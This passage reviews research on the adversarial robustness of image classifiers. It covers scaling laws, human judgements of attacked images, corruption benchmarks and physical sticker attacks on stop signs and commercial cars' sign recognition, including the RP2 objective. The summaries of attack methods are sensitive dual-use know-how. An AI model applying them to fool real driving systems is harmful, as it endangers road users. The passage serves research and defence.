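| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 90.03% | 0.17% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 66.9 million | 83.31% | 1.59% |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 221.4 million | 82.52% | 1.67% |

VGG-16 comes last, but even the best of the five networks classifies less than 3% of the images correctly under attack, and a stronger attack might reduce that to zero. Size doesn't help either, since the largest network has 15 times as many weights as VGG-16 and still misclassifies more than 98% of the images.

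Vision transformers are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), a single FGSM step at 8/255 reduced one transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.28% to 22.58%. The table is labelled as an ℓ1 test, but the FGSM attack changed all 150,528 input values, as an ℓ∞ attack does. FGSM is a weak attack, so the transformer's true robust accuracy is probably much lower.

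Older studies compared the size of the change needed to cause a misclassification, and reached opposite conclusions. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) tested attacks on eight ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones generally needed larger changes. For one tiger shark picture, the largest change to any pixel value was 1 step on the 0–255 scale for VGG-16 and 9 steps for the more accurate ResNet-152.

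Two years later, Su and colleagues found that accuracy went with fragility among 18 ImageNet networks. They fitted a formula for the average ℓ∞ change that gave an image a randomly chosen wrong label:

change = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062.

AlexNet has an error rate of 43.1%, and the formula gives a change of about 10 steps. VGG16 has an error rate of 28.5% and a change of about 7 steps. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 networks, has an error rate of 17.3% and a change of about 3 steps.

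Different attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues calculated one direction for each image and moved along it until the label changed. Like FGSM, this can miss much closer adversarial examples, so a large distance may only mean that the attack worked poorly on that network. Su and colleagues used iterative attacks and searched for the smallest change that altered the label, which makes their distances more reliable.

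However, their formula has limited generality because they fitted it to only six of the 18 networks, the ones with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most fragile of all 18, so low accuracy does not make a network robust. They found that networks in one family had similar robustness despite large differences in size, and concluded that architecture matters more than the number of weights. But the families also differed in age and training methods. In any case, the formula gives a change of less than 8 steps for both VGG16 and NASNet, even for a random target label, and an untargeted attack needs a smaller change.

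*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measures a different kind of robustness, so it does not contradict the results above. Its "attack success rate" falls by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. That rate is an average over random changes, masks and image corruptions, and none of these tests uses gradients to search for a worst case.

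### Architecture with adversarial training

Architecture could matter more among adversarially trained networks, since their robust accuracies are not all close to zero. Comparing two leaderboard entries rarely shows whether it does, because they usually also differ in size, training method and data. Entries for WideResNet-28-10 alone range from 0.00% to 67.73% in robust accuracy.

Some pairs of networks come closer to differing in only one respect. The pairs in the table come from RobustBench, from Wu and colleagues, and, for ImageNet at 4/255, from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). ViT-B/2 is a medium vision transformer and ViT-L/2 is a large one.

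| What changed | Networks compared | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16 to ViT-B/2 | 70.69% | 71.31% |
| Architecture | ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) to Swin-L (transformer), ImageNet | 60.1% | 62.3% |
| Size | WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, 100 million synthetic images | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| Size | ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | 71.31% | 72.17% |
| Length of training | ViT-L/2, 2,000 to 10,000 rounds | 72.17% | 74.97% |
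| Training method | WideResNet-34-10, 2018 to 2022, no extra images | 44.04% | 58.04% |
| Data | WideResNet-70-16, without and with extra real images | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| Data | ViT-B/2, without and with synthetic images (tested with PGD) | 56.85% | 73.77% |

The changes in training method and data gave gains of 9 to 17 points, while the two changes of architecture gave about 1 and 2 points. Both architecture gains are uncertain. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have almost the same number of weights and similar training, but the researchers tested them on 1,000 images, for which the margin of error is about 3 points per network. ViT-B/2 and the WideResNet were trained on the same 50 million synthetic images, but with different optimizers and values of β.

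Wu and colleagues checked whether the optimizer, the rule for updating weights, explains their result. When they retrained a WideResNet-28-10 with the optimizer they used for transformers, its robust accuracy rose only from 67.31% to 67.42%. ViT-B/2 trained with the WideResNets' usual optimizer reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06%. A fair comparison therefore needs settings chosen for each architecture, because identical settings can favour one of them.

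The transformer is clearly more efficient. ViT-B/2 matches the WideResNet with 85 million weights instead of 267 million, and needs a little over half as much computation per image.

Which architecture performs best also depends on the amount of data. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, reports that small transformers generally do worse than ResNets on small datasets. Wu and colleagues attribute earlier failures of this kind to overfitting, and their data support this explanation. ViT-B/2's clean accuracy was 77.16% without synthetic images and 94.40% with nine synthetic images for every real one.

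On ImageNet, *EasyRobust* (2025) finds adversarially trained transformers ahead of convolutional networks. But its small transformer also scored 3.7 points higher than one of the same size from an earlier project, so some of the lead may come from the training. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues, who matched a transformer and a ResNet-50 in size, trained both with the transformer's recipe, and found no difference in adversarial robustness.

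Smaller changes to a network's design also have small effects. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares eight add-on modules for a ResNet-18, using the same training recipe and no extra data. The plain network is 44.28% accurate under AutoAttack. The modules change this by −0.9 to +3.0 points, and the paper's own module performs best.

There is little comparable evidence for VGG16. The version with large-margin training in *Does simple trump complex?* has 33.24% robust accuracy, 11 points lower than that plain ResNet-18. This doesn't show that the VGG architecture caused the gap, because the two networks were trained differently, and changing only the training method has made a 14-point difference on one WideResNet.

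### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually give clean and robust accuracy but leave out what a standard network of the same kind would have scored. Bunzel filled in the missing number for 186 networks on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* compares each one's clean accuracy with that of the best standard network, and with that of a standard network of the same architecture. These are the average differences, in percentage points:

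| Images and budget | Robust networks | Against the best standard network | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the better measure of what adversarial training costs, because the best standard networks are often of a newer type. But 94 of the 184 matches across the four groups are approximate. Nobody has published a standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, for example, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of a WideResNet-40-8. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match at 8/255, the average cost is 7.92 points, so the approximations seem to matter little there. On CIFAR-100 they matter more, with a cost of 13.96 points for exact matches and 17.47 for all. (Some of the paper's figure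 captions contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 network below 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.49%.)

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on which standard model is used for comparison. The standard WideResNet-28-10 has an accuracy of 96.0% in Bunzel's results and 94.78% on RobustBench. The robust WideResNet-28-10, with 92.44% clean accuracy, is therefore 3.6 points below the first and 2.3 points below the second.

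An average over every entry mixes good and bad defences. It includes the four networks that lost little clean accuracy but have almost no robustness, and many older networks that newer ones have beaten on both measures. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard network. That still means about 635 errors on the 10,000 unaltered test images, compared with 50 for the standard network.

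Those ten networks learned from millions of synthetic images or from additional real ones, and most standard networks of the same architecture did not. A standard network trained on the same data might do better than its published score, and the true loss of accuracy would then be larger than *VanillaBench* shows. Measuring it properly would require training the standard and adversarially trained versions on the same images, which Bunzel suggests as future work for architectures that lack a published standard score.

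### How far more computing could go

More data, larger networks and longer training have all helped. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether enough of them would close the rest of the gap, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs to predict the result of a larger one.

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images each. The images came from seven versions of three generators. Their FID scores, which measure how far a set of synthetic images differs statistically from the real ones (0 means no difference), ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. They did more than 200 training runs in all.

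One of their formulas predicts the loss from the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the FID:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E,

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28), E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is left over however large both become, and only better images can lower it. A straight line then converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

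accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

For the record network, with 366 million weights, 500 million training samples and a FID of about 1.65, the predicted loss is 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695. This corresponds to 73.7% accuracy, very close to the measured 73.71% under AutoAttack. (PGD usually gives a figure about one point higher than AutoAttack, so the match is partly luck.)

The formula also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images with the same amount of computing, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

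Most of the predicted loss for the record network is E, the part that scaling cannot remove. With perfect synthetic images (FID = 0) and unlimited computing, the loss falls only to 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. With images as good as those from the study's best generator, the accuracy limit is about 84%.

Getting near 90% would also be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billion times fewer. They conclude that progress requires better training algorithms and architectures, not just more computing.

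The ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size, because it comes from extending a curve across nine orders of magnitude. Another of their formulas leaves a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a ceiling of 87% under the same conversion. All the networks were WideResNets trained with one method, and Wu and colleagues' transformer has since passed the record with fewer weights and lower-quality images. The 10³⁰ estimate therefore applies only to the 2024 method.

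### People looking at the altered images

A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the fitted curve, or it could mean that some altered images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the altered versions, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions as well.

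On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, and they did about 25% better on the unaltered ones. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the 90% ceiling from the scaling law.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the judges chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had added parts of another animal or object. The rest showed nothing clearly recognisable.

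The numbers are rough for several reasons. The three judges knew what the study was about, and they are too few to represent human vision in general. They also mislabeled at least a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of the 727 images were probably hard to label before the attack. Nobody checked the other 7,371 images, and the assumption about them pushes the estimate up.

The 90.46% is people's accuracy on images altered to fool the network, so it isn't equivalent to a network's robust accuracy, which is measured with attacks on the network itself. An attacker who could calculate gradients for a human observer would presumably reduce human accuracy further. The agreement between the study and the scaling law is therefore only suggestive, because the two figures measure different things.

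Other studies support the main finding that small changes to an image can alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) in which adversarial images misled people who saw them briefly, but generally not those who had enough time. More time may not help with images made against robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network has had adversarial training. Most of the faint patterns that mislead an ordinary network have little effect on a robust one, so the attacker has to change something closer to the visible content.

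*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that was shown two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. The audience saw a road in the picture that had originally shown a house, and a mountain in the one that had shown the sea, which matched the network's classifications. With only two pictures and a lecture audience, this evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the other results.

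Robust networks do not necessarily see as people do. Reznik and colleagues searched the inputs of an image generator until it produced an image that one robust ImageNet classifier confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and another gave a different label, such as "race car". They made 1,008 such images from four classifiers, and 60 participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per image.

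The four classifiers matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each image compared two of the classifiers, and each human choice agreed with exactly one of them, so the average over the four had to be 50%. The classifiers' figures therefore show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

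A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share some of what people see, but considerably less than people share with each other. The images were not small alterations of photographs, so the study doesn't show how often a change of 8/255 would mislead a person.

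### What a ceiling means for the benchmark

If a change within the budget makes a horse look like a dog to people, a network that answers "dog" agrees with them but is still counted as wrong. Croce and colleagues justified the usual budgets by arguing that changes within them should not alter the true label, but at 8/255 this appears to be false for a minority of CIFAR-10 images. The large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes don't rule out such label changes, because a picture can look like a dog without being close to any dog picture in the dataset.

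A network with 95% robust accuracy would probably be giving the original label to some pictures it no longer fits after the attack. Such pictures also appear in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks like a cross between a horse and a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, and the network still has to learn to label it "horse".

The ceiling excuses only a small part of today's failures. The record network's results on the 10,000 test images divide as follows:

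| Outcome under attack | Images |
|---|---|
| Right | 7,371 |
| Wrong, though the judges could still recognise the original class | 1,902 |
| Wrong, and judged invalid | 727 |

Almost three quarters of the record network's errors are on images that still show the right class. Confusing images explain even less of the failure of an undefended VGG16, which has 0% robust accuracy. Even if all of its altered images were as confusing as those made against the record network, people would label about 90% of them correctly.

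Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark and ask for attacks that preserve what a picture shows. Without the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. But AutoAttack changes images differently for each network. An image made unrecognisable by the attack on this network might stay clear in an attack on another, so a fixed list of exclusions would not suit every network, and collecting new human judgements for each network would be slow and expensive.

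## Other norms, random noise and natural corruption

The record network's robust accuracy of 73.71% covers only ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Training against such changes might still help with others, so researchers have also tested other norms, rotations, random noise and ordinary damage such as blur and fog.

### Training against one norm, attacking with another

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against different norms and then attacked each network in three norms. These are some of their results, rounded:

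| Trained against | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83% | 51% | 57% | 16% |
| ℓ2 | 90% | 28% | 62% | 47% |
| All three norms | 81% | 48% | 64% | 53% |

The ℓ∞-trained network does well against ℓ2 attacks, probably because an evenly spread ℓ2 change of 0.5 is well within the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 budget of 12, however, lets an attacker move twelve values from one end of the scale to the other, and the network's training included no such spikes. The third network still classifies 47% of images correctly when an attacker can use the most effective norm for each image.

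In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues tested several networks with a smaller ℓ1 budget of 4, using a version of APGD made for that norm. That budget is enough to move four values across the whole scale, or about 128 values by 8 steps each. The last column is calculated from their success rates and numbers of initially correct images:

| Network | Trained against | Attack success rate | Accuracy left |
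|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | nothing | 96.04% | 3.8% |
| XCiT-S12, a vision transformer | ℓ∞ | 28.50% | 64.4% |
| PreActResNet-18 | all three norms | 12.14% | 71.8% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ℓ1 | 8.65% | 79.5% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks seems to help a lot at this budget, but the attack still succeeded more than three times as often on the ℓ∞-trained network as on the ℓ1-trained one. The networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the table does not show exactly how much each kind of training contributed.

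Shirian and colleagues also limited how far the ℓ1 attack could move any single value. On an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a limit of 8 steps lowered the success rate only from 96.91% to 93.02%. Those changes also fit within the usual ℓ∞ budget, so the attack hardly needed the larger changes to single values that ℓ1 allows. On the ℓ∞-trained transformer, even a limit of 64 steps reduced APGD's successes by more than 5%, which suggests that some of them relied on very large changes to a few values. The same limit reduced the successes of SLIDE, a weaker attack, by less than 3%, so the result depends partly on the attack.

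### Rotations and shifts

Norms are a poor measure of some changes that people barely care about. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change pixel values at a sharp edge by most of their range, although the picture still shows the same thing.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. Only three numbers describe such a change, so they could try every combination on a grid. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from about 93% to under 10% with the worst combination for each picture, and to about 60% with a random one.

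A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks also ended below 10%. It had learned to ignore small changes to pixel values, but not to recognise tilted objects. Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures helped more but did not remove the problem.

### Probabilistic robustness

The difference between random and worst-case rotations also exists for changes to pixel values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare networks by their probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random change leaves the label right:

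PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ within the budget.

A single bad δ makes an image count as a failure in robust accuracy, but it may hardly affect PR. Suppose the linear classifier from the theory section gives an image a total of 0.1. An attacker can change the label with about a tenth of the 8/255 budget, while random changes of the full 8/255 do so about once in 200 million tries. The image therefore has a PR of practically 100%, even though it counts as a failure in robust accuracy.

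PRBench, released in November 2025, covers 229 networks, ten architectures, seven datasets and 13 training methods. Zhang and colleagues made 100 random changes to each test image and calculated two scores. One is the average PR, and the other is the share of images whose PR is above a threshold such as 99%. Both scores count only images that the network classified correctly before the change. These are the average PR scores for CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks under uniform noise, with clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for comparison:

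| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR at 8/255 | PR at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network passed the 99% threshold on 89.82% of the images it had classified correctly, which means that at most one of the 100 random changes gave a wrong label. AutoAttack fooled it on all of them. (A hundred tries are too few to be sure about any one image. If the true PR is 98%, the image still passes the 99% threshold about 40% of the time.)

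Larger pre-trained networks do better under random noise but no better in the worst case. A large vision transformer with ordinary fine-tuning has a PR of 88.07% at 0.12, compared with 47.07% for the ResNet-18, but both have 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves PR "for free" and usually beats methods designed for random changes. That conclusion depends on leaving out the images a network misclassified from the start. The PGD-trained network gets 16% of them wrong before anybody adds noise. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy counts those images as failures:

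| Training | 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| On images with Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

By this measure, training with Gaussian noise is better than adversarial training up to 0.1 and about equal at 0.12, which is roughly 31 steps. Adversarial training is clearly better when the noise is heavier. If the test noise at 0.12 is Gaussian instead of uniform, adversarial training leads by about 77% to 66%. But noise training is much faster. A round with uniform noise takes 3 seconds on PRBench's hardware, the same as ordinary training, compared with 30 seconds for PGD.

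### CIFAR-10-C

Independent noise in every pixel is only one of the things that can go wrong with a photograph. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced test sets with 15 kinds of damage:

| Group | Kinds of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
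| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each kind has five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies all 75 combinations to the 10,000 test images, for a total of 750,000 pictures. The usual score is a plain average:

corruption accuracy = average over 15 kinds and 5 severities of the accuracy on that version of the test set.

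For ImageNet-C, the larger version, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each kind of corruption by AlexNet's error on the same kind, then average the results. This stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the score.

Corruption tests use the same pictures for every network and don't search for the worst one, so a weak attack can't inflate the score. Training on the same corruptions can still inflate it. The average can also hide a serious weakness. A network with 95% accuracy on 14 kinds of corruption and 25% on fog would average 90.3%.

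### Adversarial training and data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, usually without searching for the worst alteration. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2020) proposed an augmentation method that puts each training image through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. The method also penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. It leaves out operations that closely match the test corruptions.

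They compared training methods on several architectures. These are the CIFAR-10-C accuracies for a WideResNet-40-2:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% |
| Adversarial | 73.8% |
| AutoAugment, a learned set of alterations | 76.1% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | 77.7% |
| AugMix | 88.8% |

Adversarial training gained less than a point, while AugMix gained almost 16. The small net gain from adversarial training averages out larger changes in both directions. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that it improves accuracy on noise and blur but lowers it on fog and reduced contrast. They attribute this to the network relying less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns after adversarial training. Noise and blur mostly damage fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast alter the coarse patterns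 the network depends on.

The size of the training budget matters too. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) showed that adversarial training is a strong baseline on these tests when the budget is well chosen and much smaller than usual. The 73.8% therefore shows that robustness to attacks at the usual budget is a poor substitute for a corruption test, but it doesn't rule out adversarial training as a protection against corruption.

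### Nine qualities of 326 networks

The largest comparison of these different kinds of robustness uses ImageNet, so its figures don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 networks on nine qualities. The table describes the scores and gives averages for 11 pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks:

| Quality | Score | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
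|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of unaltered images classified correctly | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial robustness | accuracy under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Corruption robustness | accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by clean accuracy | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Robustness to other domains | accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and similar images, divided by clean accuracy | 0.60 | 0.63 |
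| Calibration error (lower is better) | gap between confidence and actual accuracy | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |
| Class balance | 1 minus the spread between classes in accuracy and confidence | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when the background comes from another class | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Shape bias | share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict | 0.29 | 0.72 |
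| Size | number of weights | 86 million | 86 million |

Only the changes in accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias are significant at the usual 5% level. The paper also lists robustness to other domains as a benefit of adversarial training, but with 11 pairs, the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 could be due to chance.

Across all 326 networks, most of the qualities were positively correlated. More accurate networks tended to have better class balance, object focus, shape bias, adversarial robustness and robustness to other domains. But adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with corruption robustness or with robustness to other domains. Among convolutional networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set, those that resisted attacks better tended to do worse on corrupted images. Among transformers, the relationship was positive.

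The adversarial scores are hard to trust because the attacks were weak. One recipe with 600 rounds of training appeared to raise adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the scores are 0.03 and 0.05, so most of the apparent gain came from the weaker attacks failing. Hesse and colleagues preferred the weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduces the scores of nearly all networks without adversarial training to almost zero, which leaves little to compare. They report that the significant correlations were the same under both tests.

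The overall ranking depended on the attack used to measure adversarial robustness. Hesse and colleagues calculate it by expressing each quality's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average network, then taking a weighted average. None of the top five networks had adversarial training when the attacks were FGSM and PGD, but all of the top five did when the attack was AutoAttack.

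### When nobody is attacking

Researchers disagree about how to test a classifier that nobody is trying to fool. Zhang and colleagues argue for testing average-case performance, since many applications only need to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level. An adversarial example that random noise would hit once in 200 million tries may never matter in practice, whereas lower clean accuracy causes errors in routine use. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with uniform noise of up to 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 would make about 740 errors and the PGD-trained one about 1,650.

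In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues argued for worst-case tests even where there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, so they can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A search for the worst case is much more likely to find the failure. This matters if one failure could have very serious consequences, or if the system runs so often that rare failures are bound to happen.

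Computing an average also requires knowing which changes are likely. At the same 0.12 setting, the ordinary ResNet-18's PR is 47% for uniform noise but 31% for Gaussian noise. A network that classifies correctly under every change within a budget will do so however those changes are distributed. This is a strong argument for worst-case robustness when the budget covers what can really happen to the pictures, but fog and rotation both fall outside the 8/255 budget.

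One attempt at a compromise is to train on the average loss over only the most damaging random changes, a quantity called conditional value at risk. In PRBench, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 89.91% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy and PR were both lower than those of the network trained on plain uniform noise, and each training round took about 20 times as long.

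When a classifier faces no attacker, the average-case argument seems stronger, as long as the test uses the kinds of corruption the system will encounter. The worst-case argument still applies to how the results are reported. An operator whose cameras often face fog needs the accuracy on fog at each severity, because a good average over 15 corruptions could hide a failure on fog.

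## Physical tests, deployed systems and safety rules

In a CIFAR-10 test, the attacker sets every pixel value that the classifier receives. An attacker outside the laboratory usually has less control, because a camera takes the picture, software crops and resizes it, and a person may check the result. These steps can block some attacks. But a real attacker need not keep changes within 8/255, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may underestimate or overestimate how well a finished product resists attacks.

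### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, described what an attacker has to overcome to fool a classifier with a real road sign:

- A camera may not register changes as faint as those in digital attacks.
- The distance, angle and lighting change as a car approaches.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the background.
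- Printers don't reproduce every colour exactly.

Their method, RP2, looks for a single visible pattern that works in many photographs at once. The attacker photographs the sign under varied conditions and adds artificial changes in cropping and brightness. An initial search over the whole sign shows where the classifier is most sensitive. The attacker then limits the pattern to stickers in those areas, shaped to look like ordinary graffiti, and minimises

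λ × ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs of L(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), target label).

M is a mask that is zero wherever there is no sticker, and T_i moves and tilts the pattern to match the sign in photograph i. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The last term is small when the classifier gives the attacker's label, in this case a speed limit, across the photographs.

They tested RP2 on two small classifiers they had trained. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy, and the other recognised mostly German signs with 95.7% accuracy. The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. For the road test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while recording on a phone, and classified every tenth frame.

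| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, laboratory | Success, road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen speed limit and had recognised the unaltered sign under the same conditions. The laboratory percentages are rough because each comes from 15 photographs. Even 15 successes out of 15 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 80%.

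These experiments showed that changes in distance and angle do not always ruin an adversarial example, but they left out much of what a car has to do. The attacker had full access to the classifier, and the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped at random instead, the average success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

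A car also needs a detector, which finds signs in the whole scene before or while labelling them. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported the finding given in its title. Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved RP2 could fool the YOLO detector.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled the system in a commercial car under real driving conditions. This showed that a commercial product could be vulnerable, but not how common the weakness is, because the result comes from a single system.

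### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on traffic sign recognition in four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They presented the work, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, so there were five functions to attack.

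The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They rebuilt three published attacks, including RP2, and used each one against both detectors. This gave six stickered versions of each sign and 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

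| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both involved the same car's stop-sign function and worked in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function.

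The low rate probably isn't due to poor reproduction of the attacks, because the rebuilt versions fooled detectors 60.5% to 98.7% of the time in the original papers' settings, close to or above the published figures. But the 6.67% and the 51.6% measure different things, since the earlier papers mostly averaged success over video frames or distances, while Wang and colleagues judged the whole approach to a sign.

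The difference matters because three of the four cars stored detected signs in memory. When the researchers showed a sign to one of these cars for as little as one second while it was stationary, then hid the sign for a minute, the car still treated the sign as present until it had driven past the sign's position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work whenever the car could otherwise detect the sign.

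Suppose stickers on a sign have an 84.8% chance of fooling a car's classifier in each of five independent frames. If the car takes a majority vote of the frames, the attack succeeds about 97% of the time. If the car stores the sign after one correct detection, the attack has to work in all five frames, which happens about 44% of the time (0.848⁵). Real frames are not independent, since stickers that work in one frame will often work in the next, so the difference between the two rules is probably smaller in practice.

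Memory makes it harder to hide a sign from a car, but easier to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough. Wang and colleagues calculated that some published hiding attacks with success rates of about 50% to 90% would drop to 6.6% or less against a system with memory, even when the attacker has full access. Attacks that create false signs had much higher success rates.

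However, memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks, because the only vulnerable car had it and the car without it resisted all six stickered signs. The cars' detectors probably differ in other ways, but outsiders can't check because the software is secret.

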